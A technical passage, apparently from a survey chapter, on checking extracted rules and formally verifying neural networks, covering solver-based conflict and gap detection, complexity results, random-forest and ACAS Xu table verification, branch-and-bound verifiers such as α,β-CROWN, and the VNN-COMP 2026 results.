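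The handbook's remedy is to ask several experts whether each important rule is true, mixing the real rules with other statements so that about half the right answers are "false". If four experts were guessing, they would all approve a rule one time in 16. The method guards against guesswork, but not against a mistake that the whole profession shares. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) explain why in *Expert system verification and validation*. An expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge, and the model can be wrong even when the software is fully verified.

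Logical checks are still worth running. The handbook's team checked PAMEX, a road-maintenance system with 327 rules, using pen and paper and found programming errors that neither its developers nor its users knew about.

### Checking numerical rules with a solver

The early tools compared the wording of conditions, which is not enough for numbers. Consider two rules for the car in the cross-wind, where x is the current sensor reading, y is the previous one and c is the change in sideways velocity:

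- Rule A: x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 2 ⇒ c ≤ 0
- Rule B: x ≤ 1.2 and y ≥ 1.5 ⇒ c ≥ 0.5

Neither rule's conditions include the other's, so the Rule Checker Program would not detect a conflict. A solver instead finds readings that satisfy both premises, such as x = 1.1 and y = 1.75. It then finds that no value of c is both at most 0 and at least 0.5, so the rules contradict each other for every x in [1, 1.2] and y in [1.5, 2]. If someone extracted both rules from a network, at least one is false, and both are false if the network outputs 0.25 in that region.

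The full procedure for a set of rules is:

1. For each pair of rules, ask whether any input satisfies both premises.
2. If so, ask whether any output satisfies both conclusions. If none does, report a contradiction and an input where it occurs.
3. Ask whether any input in the permitted range makes every premise false, and report it as a gap.

For example, rules A and B leave a gap at x = 0 and y = 0. The gap would be a fault in a complete description of a controller, but it may be intentional in a specification, since specifications often omit inputs for which any behaviour is acceptable.

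The solver does not identify which rule is wrong, but here we can find out by comparing each rule with the specification. The car stays on the road if |c + 2x − y| is below 1.25. With readings of 1.5 and then 1.2, the car is drifting back towards the centre and 2x − y is 0.9, so c must be below 0.35. Rule B requires at least 0.5 and therefore breaks the specification. Rule A is always compatible with the specification, because 2x − y is never negative when x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 2, so some c at or below zero always meets it.

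This comparison needs a slightly different query because the limit on c now depends on x and y. With a single output, each condition sets a lower or an upper limit on c, so the solver can look for an input where no value of c satisfies both a lower and an upper limit. For Rule B and the specification, this happens where 0.5 ≥ 1.25 − 2x + y.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Suppose that a car can brake, cruise or accelerate, and that three engineers each write a rule:

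- If an obstacle is within 50 metres, do not accelerate.
- If the car is below the motorway's minimum speed, do not cruise.
- If a lorry is close behind, do not brake.

Any two of these rules leave one action available, but when all three apply, they leave none, so a checker that compares only pairs will miss the contradiction. Preece and colleagues' definition of ambivalence covers sets of conclusions of any size, but the Rule Checker Program and CHECK compared only pairs.

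Checking pairs of rules is enough when each conclusion confines one numerical output to a single interval, as in Rules A and B. If every two intervals in a finite collection overlap, some number lies in all of them, so a conflict among many such rules always includes a conflict between two. This no longer holds when conclusions exclude a value, like "do not brake", or when they link several outputs. For example, any two of the conditions a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ −1 can hold together, but all three cannot. For rules like these, the checker has to list the smallest groups of incompatible conclusions, as in the highway handbook, and then check whether all the premises in each group can hold at once.

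### Wurm's results on rule sets

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is to check whether a set of rules is consistent and exhaustive. A set is consistent if some network obeys all of its rules. It is exhaustive if, for every input, at most one output agrees with all the rules. For instance, the set containing "if x ≤ 0, output 0" and "if x ≥ 0, output 0" is both consistent and exhaustive. Without the second rule, it is still consistent but no longer exhaustive, because both the constant zero and max(0, x) obey it. Rules that cover every input can also fail to be exhaustive, because they may still allow a range of outputs.

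Consistency is defined in terms of a network because two rules can conflict for a network even when no input satisfies both premises. For example, a ReLU network's output changes continuously with its input, so it cannot obey both "if x < 1, then c ≤ 0" and "if x ≥ 1, then c ≥ 0.5". The three-step procedure would miss this conflict. Replacing < with ≤ in the premises before running the solver fixes this when the conclusions use ≤ or ≥, because a continuous output that is at most 0 for every x below 1 is also at most 0 at x = 1. Wurm proves that a ReLU network that obeys all the rules exists if the inputs satisfying different premises are some distance apart and each conclusion permits at least one output.

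Wurm proves that deciding whether rules are consistent is coNP-hard in general. The proof uses the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a set, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". One rule requires the output to be 0 always, and another requires it to be 1 whenever the inputs are zeros and ones that satisfy every clause. If no such inputs exist, the second rule never applies and a network that always outputs 0 obeys both. If they do exist, the rules contradict each other on those inputs. A fast consistency checker would therefore solve the clause problem quickly too.

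The difficulty in this proof comes from the complicated premise. If each premise is a plain list of intervals, like those of Rules A and B, we can check whether two premises overlap by comparing end points for each input. Finding gaps is still hard. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are false and c is true, a condition that can be written as a list of three intervals. Together, the lists for all the clauses leave a gap exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Wurm uses such gaps to prove that exhaustiveness is coNP-hard, requiring an output of zero wherever the puzzle fails and leaving the output free at any solution. The difficulty hardly matters for a handful of inputs but can matter for dozens.

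Wurm also proves that if a finite set of rules is consistent and exhaustive, any ReLU network that obeys it is constant. The theorem concerns rules whose premise is about the input alone and whose conclusion is about the output alone. The inputs can be grouped by which rules apply to them, and finitely many rules give finitely many groups. The same conclusions apply to every input in a group, so if these allow only one output, the whole group shares it. The network can therefore produce only finitely many outputs. But a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot move from one value to another without passing through everything in between. It therefore has only one value.

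Wurm's own proof constructs a second network that satisfies the same rules. Suppose that a network outputs x for each input x between 0 and 1, and that no rule's premise starts or stops applying within that interval. The new network first raises each input in the interval by half its distance to the nearer endpoint, then applies the original network. An input of 0.5 now gives 0.75, while 0 and 1 give the same outputs as before. The function is different, but the original network also gave each of these outputs somewhere in the interval, so every rule still holds. ReLUs can compute the shift, so the new network is also a ReLU network.

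The theorem does not apply to class labels, because a label can jump. The braking network's score is continuous, but its decision switches directly from "cruise" to "brake". The label is the same everywhere inside a decision region, so moving inputs within the region does not change it. One rule that describes the whole braking region and another that describes the rest form a finite, consistent and exhaustive set, even though the network is not constant.

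Demanding an exhaustive set of simple rules therefore makes little sense for numerical outputs. An engineer can instead measure how wide a range of outputs the rules permit at each input, or allow conclusions that refer to the input, such as "the score is 2v − g". Wurm does not settle whether adding monotonicity rules could single out a non-constant function. Monotonicity rules alone cannot, because every constant function satisfies all of them.

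### Decision trees

In a decision tree, each test sends an input down exactly one branch, so every input reaches exactly one leaf, with no overlaps or gaps. *Knowledge Modeling*, another chapter of the highway handbook, recommends this structure for organising large rule bases. The top level of PAMEX, for example, divides road problems into 27 regions using three variables with three ranges each, and a small expert system handles each region. Proving that each small system meets a requirement proves it for the whole system.

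When each leaf holds a decision instead, the check is very simple. Suppose someone replaces the braking network with this tree:

| Speed v (m/s) | Gap g (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | up to 15 | brake |
| up to 10 | over 15 | cruise |
| over 10, up to 20 | up to 40 | brake |
| over 10, up to 20 | over 40 | cruise |
| over 20 | any | brake |

The specification requires the car to brake whenever g ≤ v²/10. Only the two "cruise" leaves could violate it, and in each the worst case is the highest speed with the smallest gap. At 10 metres per second the car needs 10 metres to stop and the gap is more than 15, while at 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres and the gap is more than 40. These two comparisons prove that the tree meets the specification for every input. If the threshold of 40 were 35, the check would fail and give a counterexample, such as a speed of 20 with a gap of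 36.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, compared seven kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs on nine questions about explaining and verifying them. One question was whether a change in a feature can only push the decision one way. For example, a higher income should never turn a granted loan into a refusal. All nine questions can be answered in polynomial time for decision trees, but none can for the other six kinds of model unless P = NP. Those six include random forests, neural networks and even plain lists of rules. Nesting the tests in a tree therefore makes a model easier to check, but a tree may need far more leaves than a list needs rules.

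### Random forests

A single tree tends to fit its training examples too closely. A random forest reduces this by training many trees on different random samples of the data and averaging their outputs. The average is usually more accurate, but a forest can't be checked one leaf at a time, because its output depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. A forest of B trees, each with d levels of tests, has up to 2^(dB) combinations of leaves, which is 2^500 for 25 trees of depth 20.

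Most of these combinations are impossible when the trees test the same input variables, because no input can reach both the "x ≤ 0" side of one tree and the "x > 5" side of another. *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani) introduced VoRF, which uses this fact. VoRF goes through the trees one at a time, tracks which inputs could have reached all the leaves so far, and abandons a combination as soon as no input remains. It checks the forest's output against the property for each combination that is left.

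They first tried it on forests that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, from six inputs. For each of 3,000 test cases, VoRF checked that the forest still gave the right answer when every input could shift by up to 0.05. The times on a desktop computer were:

| Trees | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 3 s |
| 15 | 11 s | 77 s |
| 20 | 84 s | 930 s |
| 25 | 449 s | 5,499 s |

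With 25 trees, the deeper forest was more accurate than the shallower one (94.5% against 90.0%) but stable around fewer test cases (29.6% against 50.3%).

Images were much harder. A forest that reads handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and its trees seldom test the same pixel, so few combinations can be ruled out. VoRF could list all the combinations for four trees of depth 10, but had not finished with five trees after 72 hours. To make the stability check feasible, the researchers let the noise affect only a 5-by-5 patch of pixels at a time. Checking the largest forest then took almost five hours, and 83.7% of the test images passed. With a smaller forest, one image failed because an invisible change to a single pixel changed the answer.

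Some properties can be checked without listing combinations. An average cannot exceed the largest value in any leaf, so one pass over the leaves gives a limit on the output. VoRF used this to prove, within seconds, that every forest's probabilities lay between 0 and 1. When the limit is too loose to settle a question, the tool lists combinations instead. Similar limits can also shorten the search. If 25 trees decide by majority and 13 have already voted to brake, the remaining 12 cannot change the outcome, so the search can skip their combinations. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani planned to add similar approximations, and their later tool VoTE uses them.

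### Collision-avoidance tables as sets

The networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu imitate lookup tables that give the best advisory for each of about 90 million states, so each table is in effect a list of about 90 million rules. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to store and check these tables exactly.

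A binary decision diagram is a decision tree over true-or-false variables that stores identical subtrees only once. For example, a diagram for the condition "(x and y) or (y and z)" can test y first. If y is false, the whole condition is false, and otherwise only x and z remain to be tested. For a fixed order of tests, each condition has exactly one diagram, so it is easy to check whether two conditions are equivalent or whether one can never be true.

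Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each input and wrote the numbers in binary, using 30 true-or-false variables in all. Neighbouring states usually receive the same advisory, so they chose a code in which neighbouring grid values differ in only one bit, which makes matching subtrees more likely. For each of the five tables, one per previous advisory, they built a diagram for the set of states that receive each advisory. Reordering the tests cut one table's diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. Each 944-megabyte table became a program of 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes, but the sizes are not directly comparable because the original tables store a score for every advisory and the diagrams keep only the best-scoring advisory.

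The neural networks are smaller still, at about half a megabyte per table, but they do not reproduce the tables exactly. In the group's comparison, five networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where the table advised no manoeuvre, but on only 57% to 70% of those where it advised a turn.

Diagrams turn every check in this section into an operation on sets. Two advisories conflict if their sets of states intersect, and there is a gap if the five sets together do not cover every state. Boniol and colleagues found no conflicts or gaps. The table gives one advisory per state, so it could hardly have had any, and the result mainly confirms that they built the diagrams correctly. To check a property, they intersect the states that satisfy its premise with those whose advisory violates its conclusion. If the intersection is empty, the property holds at every grid state. Otherwise,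 each state in the intersection is a counterexample.

They applied this to the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks. Six, including property 8, held on every table to which they apply. Katz and colleagues found a network that violates property 8, but since its table satisfies the property, the network probably acquired that fault in training. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 each failed on two or three tables, and every counterexample was an actual entry in the original table.

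These failures are weaker evidence than they appear for Boniol and colleagues' view that the tables conflict with properties proved on the networks that imitate them. Katz and colleagues checked properties 5 and 7 on one network each, for encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", and the table for that case satisfies both. Their failures are in tables for other previous advisories, which the original claims did not cover. Properties 1 and 2 are about the score of "clear of conflict", but the diagrams contain no scores, so the versions that failed must be different statements.

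Diagrams also make it easy to compare one input with another, which is harder for verifiers that accept only a separate interval for each input. For example, the group added a property that the advice should be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster than one's own aircraft. The property held on all five tables. The group describes this intruder as approaching, although a slower aircraft behind would be falling back.

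### Specifications that contradict one another

A specification has the same form as a rule, so the same procedure can compare two specifications. The braking controller must brake whenever g ≤ v²/10. Suppose passengers complain about needless braking, and someone adds a second specification forbidding braking when the obstacle is at least two and a half seconds away, that is, when g ≥ 2.5v. A solver that looks for an input satisfying both premises finds a speed of 28 metres per second and a gap of 75 metres. The first specification requires braking because the car needs 78.4 metres to stop, while the second forbids it because the obstacle is more than 70 metres away, the distance the car covers in two and a half seconds.

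The two premises overlap at every speed from 25 metres per second upwards. On a wet road, where stopping takes v²/5 metres, they overlap from 12.5 metres per second. A team that tested only at town speeds on dry roads would never see the conflict. Without this check, they might keep training new networks and find that each violates one specification or the other. Training cannot resolve the conflict, so someone has to decide which specification to change.

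Designers face the same kind of choice with the ACAS Xu tables. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, but the tables for a previous weak turn contain states that violate it. If designers extend the property to those cases, no network can both satisfy it and reproduce the tables exactly. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the higher-level properties should count as the truth about the system. A solver can show engineers the states where the tables and properties conflict, but engineers need to know about flying to choose which to follow.

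Relational properties can cause conflicts even between rules that never apply to the same input. Suppose a car should brake when the gap is over 2 metres and up to 5. At speeds up to 1 metre per second, it should cruise when the gap is 2 metres or less, so that it can creep forward to park. These rules do not overlap. Now add the requirement that, at a fixed speed, a smaller gap must never change the decision from "brake" to "cruise". At 1 metre per second the car must brake at a gap of 3 metres and cruise at 1.5, which breaks the requirement. Any two of the three conditions are compatible, so to find the conflict the solver has to check all three together on two inputs with the same speed and different gaps.

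## Checking a neural network against a specification

A trained network is a list of weights. To check it against a specification, a verifier has to work out which outputs those weights can produce over a whole range of inputs. The car in the crosswind is a convenient example. Its specification, derived earlier from limits on wind and sensor error, is:

for all x and y between −3.25 and 3.25, |c + 2x − y| < 1.25

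Here x and y are the current and previous sensor readings, and c is the network's output. Write z for 2x − y, which runs from −9.75 to 9.75 over the permitted readings, and consider two very small networks:

- Network A: c = −ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)
- Network B: c = −0.85·ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

Each has two hidden units, which receive z and −z. In network A, at most one unit is on at a time and the output is always −z. So c + z is always zero, and the network meets the specification. A person can see this easily, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works on networks too large for a person to read.

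### Bounding the output

The verifier negates the specification and looks for permitted readings that make c + z at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. If there are none, the network meets the specification.

The method that takes the least computation is a direct search, which starts from a pair of readings and repeatedly makes the small change that raises c + z fastest. In network B, c + z equals 0.15z whenever z is positive, so a search that starts where z is positive raises c + z until it reaches x = 3.25 and y = −3.25. At that point z is 9.75, c is −8.2875 and c + z is 1.4625. This exceeds the permitted 1.25, so the verifier has found a counterexample and can stop.

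The same search on network A finds no violation, but one could still exist. The verifier therefore calculates bounds on the network's output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Since z lies between −9.75 and 9.75, each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 9.75. That puts c between −9.75 and 9.75, and c + z between −19.5 and 19.5. These bounds are correct but useless, because interval arithmetic doesn't track how c depends on z. The sum could reach 19.5 only if c and z were both 9.75, but c is −9.75 when z is 9.75.

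Linear relaxation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. A unit whose input is always positive, or always negative, is already linear and needs no approximation. For an undecided unit, whose input could have either sign, the verifier draws one line above the ReLU's bent graph and one below it:

0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 4.875

The same lines with −z in place of z bound the second unit. In network A, c + z is then at most

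−0.5z + (−0.5z + 4.875) + z = 4.875

The terms in z cancel. The matching lower bound is −4.875, so the range is a quarter as wide as before. In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing the units in each layer with their lines until only the inputs remain.

The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, because every such line through the origin lies on or below the ReLU's graph. Researchers call this slope α, and a bad choice loosens the bound. With α at 0 or 1, the upper bound for network A would be 9.75. The best choice, 0.5, gives a bound of 4.875, which is still too high to prove the specification.

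### Splitting undecided units

The verifier now splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of an undecided unit. Take the first unit of network A:

- On: z is at least 0, so the second unit's input, −z, is never positive and that unit is off. The output is −z, and c + z is exactly 0.
- Off: z is at most 0, so the second unit passes on −z. The output is again −z, and c + z is exactly 0.

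The specification is proved because both cases satisfy it and together cover every permitted reading. The same split on network B gives exactly 0 when the first unit is off and 0.15z when it is on. Neither case contains an undecided unit, so the bounds are exact, and the input that gives the highest value is the counterexample. The verifier would have found this counterexample even if the initial search had failed.

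This method is called branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set it out for any ReLU network, in roughly these steps:

1. Put the whole problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue, replace its undecided units with lines, and bound the output.
3. If the bound rules out a violation, discard the problem.
4. Otherwise choose an undecided unit and add two problems to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off.
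5. Stop with a proof when the queue is empty, or with a counterexample as soon as one turns up.

The procedure always ends, because once every unit is fixed the network is linear and its bounds are exact. With K units, however, there may be 2^K cases, so the main challenge is to settle most of them early. Success depends heavily on which unit the verifier splits first.

A split usually tightens the bound, but it can loosen it if the verifier searches for good slopes separately in each case and finds worse ones after the split. Ren and colleagues tested this on five image networks. In four of them, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths from the original problem to a final case, compared with 72% in the fifth. Because the trend is so regular, they fix several units at once, check whether that settles the case, and go back if they have split more than necessary. This cut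 the average running time by 17% to 30%.

A verifier can split the inputs instead of the units. Interval arithmetic alone can prove network A correct if we cut the range of x into 20 equal parts and the range of y into 11, because c + z then stays within 1.241 of zero in each of the 220 boxes. Splitting on one unit needed only two cases. Input splitting works well when a network has few inputs, but the number of boxes multiplies with each additional input.

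Input splitting can also measure how much of a range fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts the input range into boxes and sorts them into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance that the property holds, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The program keeps cutting undecided boxes until little probability remains in them. For network B, if readings were spread evenly over the permitted square, about 1.2% of them would break the specification. The accuracy of such a figure depends on the assumed distribution, which is one more environment assumption.

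### What the counterexample means for the car

Network B breaks the specification, but it would not drive the car off the road, because the specification is stricter than necessary at extreme readings. Across all combinations of two positions on the road, with sensor errors and wind shifts within their limits, the car can get at most 2.9875 metres from the centre line in the next step, and the road's edge is at 3 metres. With a weight of −0.84 instead of −0.85, the car could get 3.07 metres from the centre line, which is past the edge.

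A better option than retraining is to check directly whether the car's next position can reach the edge. The equations for the car's motion are linear, so an engineer can do this by making the two positions, the two sensor errors and the wind shift the inputs of the query. Network B passes this check. The drawbacks are that the query has five inputs instead of two and the specification is no longer only about the network.

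### From Reluplex to α,β-CROWN

Early attempts gave the whole problem to a general SMT solver, with each ReLU written as a choice between "on" and "off". The rest of a network is linear and easy to handle. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth of the solver's search space to these choices.

The Reluplex solver, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities by adjusting one variable at a time. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input and another for its output, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the two may temporarily be inconsistent. For example, the solver might assign an input of −2 and an output of 3, although a ReLU outputs 0 for any negative input. It then corrects one of the variables and continues,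 splitting a unit only when such corrections don't remove the inconsistency. This let Katz and colleagues verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

The strongest verifier today, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It runs branch and bound with linear relaxation on graphics processors, which can bound many cases in parallel. The α in its name stands for the adjustable slopes, which it tunes by gradient ascent. The β stands for a technique that uses the condition behind each split, such as z ≥ 0, when calculating the bounds. The verifier also adds inequalities (cutting planes) that exclude impossible combinations of unit states. For smaller networks, it can call a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

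*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the team's account of a new step in the tool that removes parts of a case already known to be safe. On one set of control problems, the step cut total running time by more than half.

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster. Reluplex needed days for some of the original properties. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks in the annual competition within the limit of 116 seconds per task, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of this speedup, but not most of it.

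### A logical puzzle inside a network

No improvement of this kind removes the exponential worst case, because a network can contain a logical puzzle. Wurm shows how to build one from a formula such as "(a or b) and (not a or not b)". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its main part is a function that ReLUs can compute:

clamp(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

This returns 0 if t is negative, 1 if t is above 1, and t itself in between. The construction has three stages:

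- For a variable with input x, one node computes clamp(2x − 1), which stands for "true", and another computes clamp(1 − 2x), which stands for "false". They are never both positive.
- Each clause gets a node that adds up the nodes for its parts and clamps the sum. In "a or b", these are the "true" nodes for a and b.
- With q clauses, the output is ReLU(sum of the clause nodes − (q − 1)).

No clause node can exceed 1, so the output reaches 1 only when every clause node equals 1. In the example, the input (1, 0) makes a true and b false, so both clause nodes equal 1 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1. If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or b", no assignment satisfies all four, and the output is 0 everywhere.

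Suppose the specification is that the output is always below 1. If a verifier proves this, the formula has no solution. If it finds a counterexample, we can get a solution by setting each variable to true when its input is above one half and to false otherwise. A fast verifier would therefore also solve the clause problem behind Wurm's result on consistent rules.

To complete the proof that verification is coNP-complete, Wurm describes a short certificate for a failure, which lists the units that are on and the specification's inequalities that hold. Given this list, the remaining constraints are linear, so a computer can check in polynomial time whether a matching input exists.

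Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned 100 random formulas into networks for the competition. The formulas had up to 100 variables, and half of them had a solution. Four tools settled all 100. These formulas are small by the standards of ordinary satisfiability solvers, so the result doesn't contradict the theory, but it does mean that problems of this size are still some distance from the worst case.

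### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP 2026 competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do now. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time scored nothing. The main track had 24 benchmarks, each a set of related tasks. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100 and the others received a proportion of that, so the maximum total was 2,400.

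| Tool | Score | Tasks settled, of 3,373 | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation, and stops if neither works, without ever splitting the problem into smaller ones. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Most failures in these benchmarks are therefore easy to find, and the more complex methods are useful mainly for proving that no failure exists.

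Vibecheck's second place is notable because AI wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year's competition, when the runner-up was NeuralSAT, a tool based on years of research. Vibecheck combines mostly published techniques, including adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its makers describe as "maybe new". It matched or nearly matched α,β-CROWN on most benchmarks and fell furthest behind on traffic-sign networks, where it settled 22 tasks and α,β-CROWN settled 36.

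The scores warrant some caution. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, Stony Brook researchers proposed three of the 24 benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven. A claimed proof also counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample, so some errors could go undetected.

### How much of the input range a proof covers

Headlines about verification tend to give the size of the network. It's a poor guide to how much anyone has proved, as some of α,β-CROWN's results in the competition show:

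| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Slight changes to one image do not change its label | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two-level lattice networks (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a given number over a whole square | 20 proved, 12 refuted |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Slight changes to one image do not change its label | 177 of 200 settled |
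| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to one image do not change its label | 123 of 200 proved |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The ten properties, over ranges of encounters | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety conditions hold in every state | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

VGG16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the proofs about it cover only inputs around 18 images. In some of those tasks, only one pixel can vary. The certificates in the last row are for very small networks, and the proofs about those networks cover the whole bounded set of states.

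The property in the image rows is called local robustness. Given one image and a small number ε, it requires the network to assign the same label to every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. Most of the competition's benchmarks test this property or something close to it. It's popular because nobody can write down which pixel patterns show a cat, but everyone agrees that an invisible change to a picture of a cat should not change its label. It avoids the embedding gap by starting from an example that someone has already labelled.

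For the same reason, such a proof does not cover the next photograph. Suppose a network takes images of 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255, and every value may shift by 2 in either direction. The neighbourhood of one image then fills less than one part in 10^5,000 of the input space, and proofs for ten thousand images would still cover almost none of it. These fractions overstate the gap a little, since nearly all of the space is meaningless noise. But no one has a formula that separates the meaningful part from the rest, so no one can specify that part for a verifier to check.

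The car's specification, by contrast, applies to every pair of readings that the sensor can produce while the car is on the road, so a proof leaves no gaps between examples. Such specifications exist where the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call their car a toy and point out that a real controller would also have to reach waypoints and avoid obstacles. They see the main challenge as building systems in which the safety-critical properties can be proved while the network can still optimise everything else.

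A network's architecture, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify. The traffic-sign networks use weights limited to 1 and −1 to save memory and energy. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, although α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

### When the time runs out

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the objective includes bounds of the kind described above, so the network learns weights that make the bounds tight. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out.

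The timeouts were unevenly spread. These are the figures for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where each colour value could shift by 2 steps out of 255:

| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct under all permitted changes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

These results don't establish which network is more robust. The standard network's proved share is nearly six points higher, but if every property that timed out were true, the wide network's share would be 74.61% and the standard one's 72.62%. Kaulen concludes that complete verification has become a bottleneck, because better training has limited practical value when nobody can establish the guarantee in reasonable time.

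Certified training also makes the networks less accurate. When each colour value could shift by 8 steps instead of 2, the trained networks classified only about 57% of unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that about 35% of images would be classified correctly under all permitted changes. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 tasks from across all six networks, including 18 tasks that had timed out in the first run. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck settled 33.

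### Comparing two runs of a network

Everything so far concerns one input at a time. To check a relational property such as monotonicity, the verifier must analyze two runs together. Wurm proves that a verifier can do this in general by placing two copies of the network side by side, giving each its own inputs, and treating the pair as one larger network. The relation between the inputs becomes the premise, and the relation between the outputs becomes the conclusion.

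For the car, one might require that a higher current reading never produces a higher output, if the previous reading is the same. A car further to one side should get at least as strong a push back. The combined network takes a previous reading y and two current readings, x and a higher one x′. With z = 2x − y and z′ = 2x′ − y, the verifier has to show that c(x′, y) is never above c(x, y). For network B there are three cases:

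- z and z′ both positive: the difference is −0.85(z′ − z), which is never above zero.
- z and z′ both negative: the difference is −(z′ − z), which is never above zero.
- z negative and z′ positive: the difference is −0.85z′ + z, the sum of two negative terms.

The fourth combination can't occur because z′ is at least z. Network B therefore has this property, even though it breaks its main specification.

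The method doubles the number of units, which can square the number of cases. It also makes loose bounds worse. If the verifier bounded the two copies separately, it would find that each output lies between about −8.3 and 9.75 and could not determine which is larger. It has to keep track of the relation between z and z′ throughout the calculation, as linear relaxation did for c and z.

Until recently, VNN-LIB, the file format that most verifiers read, made it awkward to state properties that compare two runs of a network. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, though each could be a long list of numbers. To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into a new model file by hand. The verifier then checked the merged file instead of the one to be deployed, and it did the same work twice because it couldn't detect that the two halves were identical.

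Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, describe the version that replaced it in May 2026. A query can now declare several networks and say how they are related:

- "Equal-to" means that two declarations refer to the same model file, as in the monotonicity check above.
- "Isomorphic-to" means that two networks have the same structure but different weights. An engineer can use it to ask whether retraining or compressing a network has changed its behaviour by more than a set amount.

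Both declarations let a verifier reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. A query can also put conditions on the output of a hidden layer, so users can state requirements about a network's internal quantities. Each query must give the type of every number, so that users know whether it concerns the rounded arithmetic that computers use or exact real numbers. Roy and colleagues checked the definition of the language in Agda.

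Several tools supported the new features within months. The 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity tasks on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. These results are better evidence of what the tools can do than of faults in the networks, since there is no obvious reason why collision advice should be monotonic. In another 50 tasks, on pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted 4. The next best tool, PyRAT, settled 40. The organisers had not yet received a description of either benchmark from its designers, so it is unclear how similar the paired networks were.

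The language still has no sines or cosines, because its arithmetic consists only of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Every query is also limited to whether inputs exist that satisfy all of its conditions. This works when searching for counterexamples to a requirement that holds "for all x and y", but not for one such as "for every position of the car, there is some steering command that keeps it on the road". A counterexample to that requirement would be a position where every command fails, and "every command" can't be expressed in a query.

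## Errors in verifiers and how proofs can be checked

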